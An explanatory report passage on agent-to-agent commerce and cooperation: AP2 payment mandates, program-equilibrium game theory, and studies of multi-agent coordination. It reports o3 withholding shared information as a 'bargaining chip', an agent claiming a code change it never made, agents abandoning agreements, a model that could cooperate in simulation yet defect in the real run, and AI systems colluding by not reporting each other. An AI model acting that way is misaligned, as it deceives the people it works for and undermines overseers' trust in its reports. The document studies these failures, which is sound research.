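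AP2 uses signed authorisations called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and with which card. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning that it authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps, which would work like this for the hotel:

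1. The traveller's agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single room at the Harbour Hotel, and the other allows a card payment of up to $200.
2. She reads and approves them on a *trusted surface*, such as a screen in her banking app that no language model controls. The signed mandates contain her agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. Her agent negotiates a price of $185. The hotel signs a checkout that lists the room, the price and the terms.
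4. Her agent signs two closed mandates, each with a hash of that checkout.
5. Her digital wallet checks the payment against the $200 limit and releases a payment token. The hotel checks that the room is one she allowed.
6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In this short delegation chain, the wallet and the payment processor receive the $200 limit and enforce it, and the hotel does not need to see it. AP2 lets a merchant process its own payments, so a hotel that does this could learn the limit, but only after agreeing on the price.

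An open Checkout Mandate can limit an agent's purchases to certain merchants and to products listed by identifier. AP2 defines no standard limit for the date of a stay or for cancellation terms, so the hotel would need a separate identifier for a refundable room on 14 November. Developers can define new types of limit, but a hotel that does not recognise one must treat it as unmet. The traveller may then have to return and approve the booking herself.

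### What the records prove in a dispute

| Record | Evidence it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The traveller allowed this agent to book within these limits | Whether the limits match what she asked for |
| Checkout signed by the hotel | The hotel offered this room on these terms for $185 | Whether it provided the room |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Her agent accepted exactly this offer | Why it chose this offer |
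| Closed Payment Mandate | Her agent authorised $185 for this checkout | Whether she should get the money back |
| Receipts | The hotel accepted the booking, and the processor accepted the payment | What happened on 14 November |

If the hotel later demands $210, its own signature shows that it agreed to a different price. If it gives the room away, the records prove that it promised the room and accepted payment, but the traveller needs other evidence that she arrived and found no room. AP2 therefore records that the hotel's commitment was created and detached, but not whether it was discharged or violated.

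AP2 has two models for recording the traveller's consent, and the second provides weaker evidence. In the first, she signs with a credential issued by an outside party, such as her bank. In the second, the company that provides her agent asks for her approval and then signs on her behalf. If she later denies having approved the booking, the main evidence comes from that company, whose agent may have made the mistake.

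AP2 also relies on the agent not to use the same open mandate for two hotels. The agent must wait for a receipt that rejects the first booking before it tries another. Wallets and payment processors may block a second attempt, but AP2 does not require them to.

There is little evidence from real use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own test system. They identified 48 threats and, assuming no extra protections, rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Their five demonstration attacks covered all eight. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because an attacker can influence the agent before anyone signs.

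### When an agent misreads its principal

AP2 supplies evidence but does not decide who pays. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves dispute resolution outside its scope. Suppose the traveller asked for a room she could cancel and ended up with a non-refundable one. The evidence depends on where the mistake happened:

- If her open mandate allowed only the refundable room, the records show that the hotel did not make a check that AP2 requires.
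- If her agent drafted a mandate that allowed both rooms and she approved it without noticing, every signature supports the hotel. Her original request might help her, but the mandate does not include that conversation.
- If she asked only for "something nice", even a complete record of the conversation would not settle the matter.

Banks may not distinguish between these cases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who has borrowed the customer's credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may also lack the information to decide otherwise, because it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments,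 is developing a way to share that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Another proposal, the Legal Context Protocol, would record the terms an agent accepts and stop expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a customer who approves a $3,000 holiday and an agent that then picks a non-refundable fare and adds insurance within that budget. Approval requests help only if people read them, and frequent requests would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

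The hotel faces the same risk if its own agent promises too much. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a human customer and a negligent statement, so it doesn't establish how a court would treat a contract between two agents.

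American Express has gone furthest in offering to cover agents' mistakes. It announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026 and published a framework for recording customers' instructions in October. Kiplinger says American Express is the only card provider currently offering such protection, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) quotes the company's terms as applying "in the future" and reports that the framework had no live integrations yet. To qualify, the agent must be registered and must send the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective (the company's examples are "best" and "really nice"), so a traveller would be better protected by asking for a refundable room on the courtyard side than for a nice, quiet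 one.

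## Commitments that depend on the other agent's program

Deposits and reputation both need a third party, either to hold money or to pass on what happened. Two agents in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate without a third party if each can read the program that will choose the other's action. The hotel's program might keep the room free only if the traveller's program gives up her backup booking, and her agent could check this rule before relying on the room.

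In game theory, players in a *program game* each submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and then cooperates or defects. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

The model assumes that each side runs the program it shows, which attestation could help establish, and that neither side can override the result. If a hotel manager can still give the room away by hand, the traveller's agent learns little from reading the hotel's program. In program games, agents therefore verify commitments in advance instead of punishing broken promises afterwards.

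### Cooperating only with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose the hotel and the traveller both submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 3. If the hotel submits anything else, the traveller's program defects, so the hotel gets at most 1. The same applies to the traveller, so neither gains by switching.

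The weakness is that the texts must match character for character. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), the computer scientist points out that an extra space breaks the match, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a changed comment, which doesn't affect what a program does. In each case both programs defect, although their programmers had the same intention.

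Two players who talk beforehand can agree on one program text, or a standards body could publish one. Strangers who write their programs separately can't rely on their texts matching. Removing spaces and comments before comparing the texts would fix the simplest mismatches, but no general method can determine whether two differently written programs always behave alike.

### Cooperating on proof

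A more robust program checks what the other program will do rather than how it is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues published this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

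Such a program never cooperates with one that defects, provided the proof system proves only true statements. It is much less obvious that two of these programs will cooperate with each other. The traveller's program needs a proof about what the hotel's program will do, but that depends on a proof about the traveller's program, so the reasoning seems circular.

*Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circle. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable" and ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*". The theorem states:

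If ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* is provable (□*P* → *P*), then it can prove *P*. A proof system therefore can't usually prove that its own proofs are reliable. If it could prove □*P* → *P* for every statement, it could prove every statement, including the false ones.

For these two programs, however, a proof makes the statement true, because finding it causes them to cooperate. Let *T* stand for "the traveller's program cooperates" and *H* for "the hotel's program cooperates".

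1. The code of the two programs gives □*H* → *T* and □*T* → *H*. The system can prove both, since it can examine the code.
2. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate, *T* ∧ *H*. A proof of *P* also yields a proof of *T* and a proof of *H*.
3. By step 1, those two proofs would make both programs cooperate. The system has therefore proved □*P* → *P*.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*.
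5. Proofs of *T* and *H* therefore exist. Each program finds the one it is looking for and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the shorter derivation for two identical programs. The version above also works if the hotel's programmer used different variable names or put the lines in another order.

The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. If each program defects when it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, the same five steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", show that both defect. Oesterheld's interviewer, Daniel Filan, compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy that the programmer has to set up to produce the good outcome.

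A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed that programs can still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to some length, provided both limits are large enough, though they don't have to be equal. But the results are hard to predict even for programs of a few lines. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when a program that defects unless it proves cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it proves defection. They also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof.

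### Cooperating on the result of a simulation

Instead of proving something about the other program, an agent could simply run it and copy its action. If both do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small amount of chance:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

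Suppose both sides submit this program. At each level of simulation, the process stops with probability ε, so the chance that it continues for *n* levels is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. The innermost program cooperates, the one that ran it copies its move, and so on outwards, so both agents always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

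A small ε makes the programs slow, but a large one invites cheating. Suppose the traveller submits Oesterheld's program, and the hotel's program defects with some small probability *d*. The hotel's program can't tell whether it is running for real or in a simulation, so it defects at the same rate in both:

- Defecting in the real run brings the hotel 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
- Defecting in the simulation makes the traveller's program defect, which leaves the hotel with 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. This can happen only if the traveller's program runs the simulation, which it does with probability 1 − ε.

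Rare defection therefore doesn't pay if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ ⅓. For larger values of *d*, both may also defect at once. The hotel's full average payoff is

3 + (3ε − 1)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*²

The last term is never positive, so if ε is at most ⅓, the hotel averages at most 3 however often it defects. A designer who tested only against a hotel that always defects would get the wrong limit for ε. At ε = 0.4, that hotel averages 2.6, so cheating seems to gain it nothing, but a hotel that defects a sixth of the time averages about 3.02.

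*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of ⅔ for ε, the probability that an agent cooperates blindly, because it uses a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator. The gain from a rare defection is then 1 instead of 2, and 1 ≤ 3(1 − ε) gives ε ≤ ⅔. A larger gain from defecting lowers this limit.

In groups of three or more, the number of simulations can grow without end. With three programs, each has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, or 1.8 at ε = 0.1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels of simulation remain, so the programs all stop together. Without a shared list, their programs still halt but can't reach every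 outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

### How the programs treat each other

| Counterpart | Exact-copy program | Proof-based program | Simulating program, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same program with an extra space | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects 90% of the time |

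Oesterheld proves that a proof-based program and a simulating program cooperate with each other, so the hotel and the traveller don't have to choose the same method. Neither program cooperates with the exact-copy program.

The third row of the table bothers some researchers, because a program that defected against an unconditional cooperator would get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a more "prudent" program that cooperates only if it can also prove that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. This stricter test can prevent cooperation. If a prudent program requires at least 95% certainty that its counterpart would punish constant defection, it will defect against a simulating program with ε = 0.1, which does so only 90% of the time. Two careful developers could therefore end up with agents that defect against each other because the certainty threshold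 and ε don't match.

Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting unconditional cooperators is always wise. A player might pick at random between a program that always cooperates and others that cooperate only with agents that cooperated with the first one. An agent that defected against the first program would then lose when it met the others.

### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Programs that read each other can cooperate, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies can achieve, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

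Many of these outcomes are lopsided. In an example from Oesterheld's interview, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. If the traveller is the second player, she averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and the hotel averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The hotel accepts this because her program will always defect if the hotel submits any other program, leaving it with at most 1. She could lower her rate of cooperation to one third, where the hotel would average 1 and no longer do better by accepting.

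The agents therefore still have to bargain, now over which programs to submit. Shared conventions could help. An equal split is an obvious choice in a symmetrical game like this one, but less obvious in a real booking, where the two sides' gains and alternatives differ.

### The race to commit first

An agent that commits first can often choose its preferred outcome. In the earlier price negotiation, the hotel would accept as little as $160 and the traveller would pay up to $200. If the hotel's agent first publishes a program that accepts only $195, the traveller's agent does best by paying $195. If the traveller's agent first publishes a program that pays only $165, the hotel does best by accepting $165.

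Both agents therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully or read the other's program. An agent may even gain by refusing to read, since a hard commitment influences only an agent that knows about it. If both commit in haste, the hotel insists on $195 and the traveller on $165, and they lose the $40 they could have shared. Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a *commitment race* in 2019.

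A protocol can remove the advantage of speed within one exchange. Each agent first sends a hash of its program, and they reveal the programs only after both hashes have arrived, so neither can adapt its program to the other's. This doesn't help against a hotel that announced its rule a month ago, and two agents that commit blindly can still choose incompatible prices.

An agent could also make early commitments unprofitable by refusing to reward them. If the traveller's program rejects any take-it-or-leave-it price above $180, the hotel gains nothing by committing to $195. But this only works if the hotel's agent knows about the rule before it commits. The two sides may also disagree about which price is fair, and then each will regard the other's rule as the aggressive one.

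*Safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2021, limit the damage from failed talks without settling who gets the better deal. (A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off.) Suppose failed talks normally end in a dispute that costs each side $10, in which the hotel bars the traveller from future bookings and she files a complaint. The two principals could tell their agents to bargain exactly as before but to walk away quietly whenever they would have started a dispute. Each side then saves $10 when there would have been a dispute, and any deal the agents would have reached stays the same. The principals don't have to predict how the talks will go or agree on a fair price.

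The agents must still bargain as if a failure would cost them $10. Otherwise they may make tougher demands and fail more often, which would make the change unsafe. Each side also needs evidence that the other has made the same change, which readable programs could provide. Even then the improvement is partial, because the room stays empty after every failed negotiation and the better deals still go to whoever commits first.

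### When transparency helps the other side

Showing a program can also reveal secrets, such as the traveller's $200 limit. Oesterheld gives this kind of explanation for why firms keep their trading programs secret in financial markets, where one firm's gain is often another's loss.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the simulation approach to players with private information. Each player's program makes both its actions and what it reveals depend on the other player's program. For example, the hotel needs to know that the traveller is arriving with a wheelchair to assign her a suitable room. Her program might disclose this only to a program that discloses its accessible rooms in return and doesn't raise the price.

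Disclosure is much less useful for her price limit. A program can prove that it contains the number 200, but not that the traveller wouldn't pay more. If she expects the programs to split the difference between the two limits, she can write 175 in hers to get a lower price, so the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified remains. Conditional disclosure works best for facts that the other side can check, such as a disability card or the number of free rooms.

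Transparency may also harm people outside the deal. If two hotels' agents can read each other's pricing programs, they can keep prices high without any contract, and guests pay more. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about developers having AI systems check one another, since the systems could cooperate by not reporting each other.

They also studied *partial transparency*, in which a program sees only some information about its counterpart. In their calculations, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. This suggests that agents can benefit without seeing everything. It also gives a developer who fears collusion a reason to limit what agents can learn about each other. The calculations covered a fixed set of programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, so they provide little evidence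 of how much two language models would have to know.

### What carries over to language models

A language model is also a program, but its text is mostly billions of numbers. Even if the hotel published its model's weights and system prompt, the traveller's agent would find no line that shows whether the hotel will keep the room.

The exact-copy method carries over most easily to AI agents, because they can compare hashes of their weights and prompts. The hotel's agent and the traveller's agent have different jobs, but they could still use the same text. Tennenholtz's general program does this by including instructions for every player and a marker for which player it is running for. A shared prompt could likewise contain instructions for both the traveller's agent and the hotel's. Each agent would have to keep its private instructions outside the shared prompt, though, and those could change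 how it behaves.

Methods that require an agent to prove facts about the other agent's program are hard to apply to large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. They prefer simulation partly for this reason, since an agent can run a model without understanding it.

But to simulate the hotel's agent, the traveller's agent needs its prompt and either its weights or access to the same model through its provider. At ε = 0.1, it also has to pay for nine simulated runs on average. The biggest problem is that the simulated agent must not be able to tell it is in a simulation. If real requests arrive with a payment token and simulated ones don't, the hotel's model could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real run.

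Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study machine-learning agents that don't have to be fully transparent. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the idea, each program bases its decision on a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. This might suit two agents built on the same model, but someone has to measure the similarity, and a measure that ignored the agents' prompts could be badly misleading.

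A simpler option is to have the language model write a short ordinary program that makes the decision. The other agent's model can then read, test or run this program, and the first model's weights no longer matter for that decision.

### Experiments with models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. For each one, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to find the right answers.

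| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the models followed the logic of the code and didn't merely recognise names such as "Tit for Tat". The best model was still wrong about one program in eight. Programs that used chance were harder to predict, which is a problem for Oesterheld's method because it depends on chance. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

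The test covers how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates, but not how it treats one that defects, which is what a cautious agent most needs to know. The people who wrote these programs also had no reason to disguise them, whereas a dishonest hotel could write code that looks cooperative but contains a hidden exception.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote a new program ten times per run, after reading the opponent's previous program and seeing the results. Each pair of programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the hotel example, or a game in which players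 collect coins on a grid.

The deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. When the researchers calculated which types would spread over time, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

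These results are only weak evidence that models can reach the kind of equilibrium Tennenholtz described. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent for earlier moves without reading the opponent's code. The programs examined that code much less after the first match, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Those strategies depend on earlier moves, so they would not work in a one-off booking with a stranger.

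*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a contest in which human programmers entered 21 programs that could read each other's source code. Some were quite intricate, but the three highest-scoring programs ignored the other player's code and acted at random.

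## Shared understanding and kept promises in teams of language-model agents

The traveller's assistant could split her trip between two agents, one for the hotel and one for the train. Both work for her, so neither gains by deceiving the other. Suppose all their messages arrive, and the train agent finds no seat for 14 November, books one for the 15th and reports the change. The hotel agent thanks it but still reserves a room for the 14th. Deposits and readable programs would not have prevented this mismatch, because neither agent had a reason to cheat.

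Researchers have studied such failures most closely in software development, where two agents' changes often affect the same code and automatic tests show whether the result works.

### The coordination gap in CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same library. In one task, both had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. One agent had to add an option to distinguish capital letters from lowercase ones, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups.

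The features were small, with about 52 changed lines on average, and the researchers had written joint solutions to confirm that they were compatible. But in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflicted when merged, so the agents had to coordinate. Each task had four steps:

1. Each agent received only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the library. It could take up to 100 actions and could not see its partner's copy.
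2. The agents could send each other messages in plain language at any time. A message appeared in the recipient's next prompt.
3. When both had finished, a program merged their changes. A small language model resolved trivial clashes, such as differences in formatting.
4. The researchers ran the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeded only if the code passed all of them.

For comparison, one agent added both features alone. The *coordination gap* is the difference in success between one agent doing all the work and several agents sharing it.

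| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved in pairs | Share of solo success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues put the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 25% in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. The abstract of *CooperBench* also gives an average drop of 30%, but that figure does not describe these two models. It is also smaller than the drop calculated from the table's counts, where pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents across all five models.

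The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave an agent enough capacity to coordinate, while a single agent often fails the hardest ones too. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, although the larger teams may also have had more features to get right.

The separate copies made this harder than ordinary teamwork, because human programmers can usually look at each other's code. But the separation also makes the test more relevant to agents from different organisations. The traveller's agent can't look inside the hotel's booking system and has to rely on what the hotel's agent reports.

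### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without the message tool and found no significant difference in success rates. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks either way. Claude pairs solved 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, and for most models these messages reduced merge conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs where an agent stated a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% of other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

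This didn't lead to more success partly because software could repair many of the conflicts anyway. With a standard merge alone, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. When the merge program could also keep both agents' changes wherever they clashed, the rates rose to 26.6% with messages and 26.7% without.

The other reason is that agents agreed on where to write but not on what. In the task with the grouping function, the two agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The new option for capital letters was supposed to be off by default, and the first agent wrote it that way. The second agent added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, then reported that the capital-letter option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction.

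The instructions may have encouraged this by directing agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges, but not to compare default values or the intended behaviour. Models with more balanced instructions might discuss meaning more often. The result still shows that a team can talk a lot and settle the wrong question. For example, the train agent and the hotel agent could agree on who may edit the itinerary without ever comparing dates.

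### Expectations, commitments and unanswered questions

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each one a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent hears what its partner is doing but works as if it had not | 42% | One agent planned to call a function that its partner was writing, and the partner said where the code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though that code would not exist |
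| Commitment: an agent does not do what it promised, or promises something its partner can't check | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code |
| Communication: the agents fail to exchange information that they need | 26% | An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred. The partner never answered, and both carried on with their own assumptions |

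The hotel agent that thanked the train agent and then booked the wrong night made the first kind of mistake. The percentages are rough because they represent 21, 16 and 13 cases, and a different sample of 50 could easily reverse the order. Assigning a cause also took judgement, since a missing piece of code could mean that the agent broke its promise or that it misunderstood what it was promising.

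Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code has to either believe the partner's reports or ignore them. The researchers propose that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that their partners can check it.

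Some successful pairs made promises specific enough to check. They divided the file by exact line numbers, as instructed, and both confirmed the division. In other cases, one agent described two complete plans and its partner only had to choose between them. Such exchanges show that the models can coordinate well, but they were too rare to show that the models do so reliably.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

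In CooperBench, an agent may fail its partner because the programming is difficult. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that difficulty. Ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece.

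Agents could request, send and submit without limit and at no cost. A sender kept its copy of the information and neither gained nor lost money by sharing it. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best strategy was to ask for whatever was missing, send whatever others asked for and submit each finished task. A program that followed this strategy completed 204 tasks on average, which served as the optimum.

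OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the optimum, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. To find out whether models were unwilling to help or unable to do the work, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- With *automatic requests*, software asked for every piece that an agent needed. The agents still had to decide whether to send information, so poor results suggested that they were withholding it.
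- With *automatic sending*, software truthfully answered every request. The agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so poor results suggested a lack of ability.

They also tested two fixes. One was an explicit protocol that spelled out the best strategy in three short instructions. The other paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum.

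| Model | No help | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 76.9% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 68.5% | 61.7% |
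| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 33.4% |

The contrast is clearest between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When software answered all its requests, o3 performed almost perfectly, so it understood the task, but it did badly when its success depended on other copies of o3 sharing information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

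o3's private notes support this reading. Yadav and colleagues found phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of them, and in one note o3 called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". They found no such phrases in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Nothing in the game rewarded bargaining, so o3 was treating a shared task as a negotiation.

The results for o3-mini don't fit this explanation. It answered 94.6% of requests when it worked without help, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Yet its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests, even though an agent willing to share should do at least as well when others ask for more. In that condition it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. The many requests may have distracted it. o3 also left more than half of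 its ready tasks unsubmitted in the same condition, so unwillingness to share can't explain all of o3's shortfall.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols fix a lack of ability and payments fix a lack of willingness. The o3 results fit this, since payment almost tripled its output and the protocol had a smaller effect. DeepSeek-R1, which had problems with both ability and willingness, gained more from the protocol. But GPT-5-mini, which looked unwilling in the automated tests, also gained more from the protocol than from payment. One of the protocol's three instructions was to send information to those who request it, so the protocol may have clarified what "cooperate" meant. A designer who isn't sure why agents fail to share could therefore start with the protocol, which is three sentences long and requires no payment per message.

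Neither repair brought any model to the optimum. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.71), so the experiment does not show that more capable models generally cooperate less, despite the paper's title. Eight models are also too few to rule out a relationship in either direction.

### Agreeing on a plan and then abandoning it

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied whether agents act on the plans they have agreed on. Two agents bought resources from a common pool for their own private projects. For example, a project worth 50 points might require three units of wood and two of stone. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If together they ordered more of any resource than the pool contained, neither received any points. Each game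 had four rounds.

The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in one attempt, when given full information about both sides. So when a pair failed, the arithmetic was unlikely to be the reason.

Across 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. This happened most often when the two agents' best plans competed for the same resources. Even when both agents could get their best result at once, they ordered too much in 6.9% of rounds.

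Messages helped much more than in CooperBench. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63.2% of the maximum joint score with messages and 18.0% without. When their goals were fully compatible, pairs earned 87.2% with messages and 56.8% without. The difference between the two studies makes sense because here the task consisted entirely of the quantities the agents discussed, and no merge program could repair a clash afterwards.

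Some failures persisted despite the messages. Agents often kept the first plan that worked, even when a better one was available, or split resources equally although their projects needed different things. They also abandoned agreements. Another language model labelled the transcripts and found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents ordered too much. In some cases, an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the first agent then worked out its order without referring to its own proposal.

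Yao and colleagues tested whether more information would help by showing both agents all the details of each other's projects. They used one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini.

| | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agent misunderstood its partner's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor plans that the agents repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
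| Share of the highest joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Giving the agents full information almost eliminated misunderstandings, but they still broke agreements about as often. A handshake that only helps agents exchange accurate facts could likewise do little to prevent broken agreements. Agents that could see everything from the start also settled on an early plan more often and stopped looking for a better one.

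The labels for misunderstandings and abandoned agreements are approximate, since the labelling model agreed only moderately with human readers. The experiment also can't always distinguish forgetfulness from self-interest, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. In games with conflicting goals, an agent that abandoned an agreement may have found an order that earned it more points.

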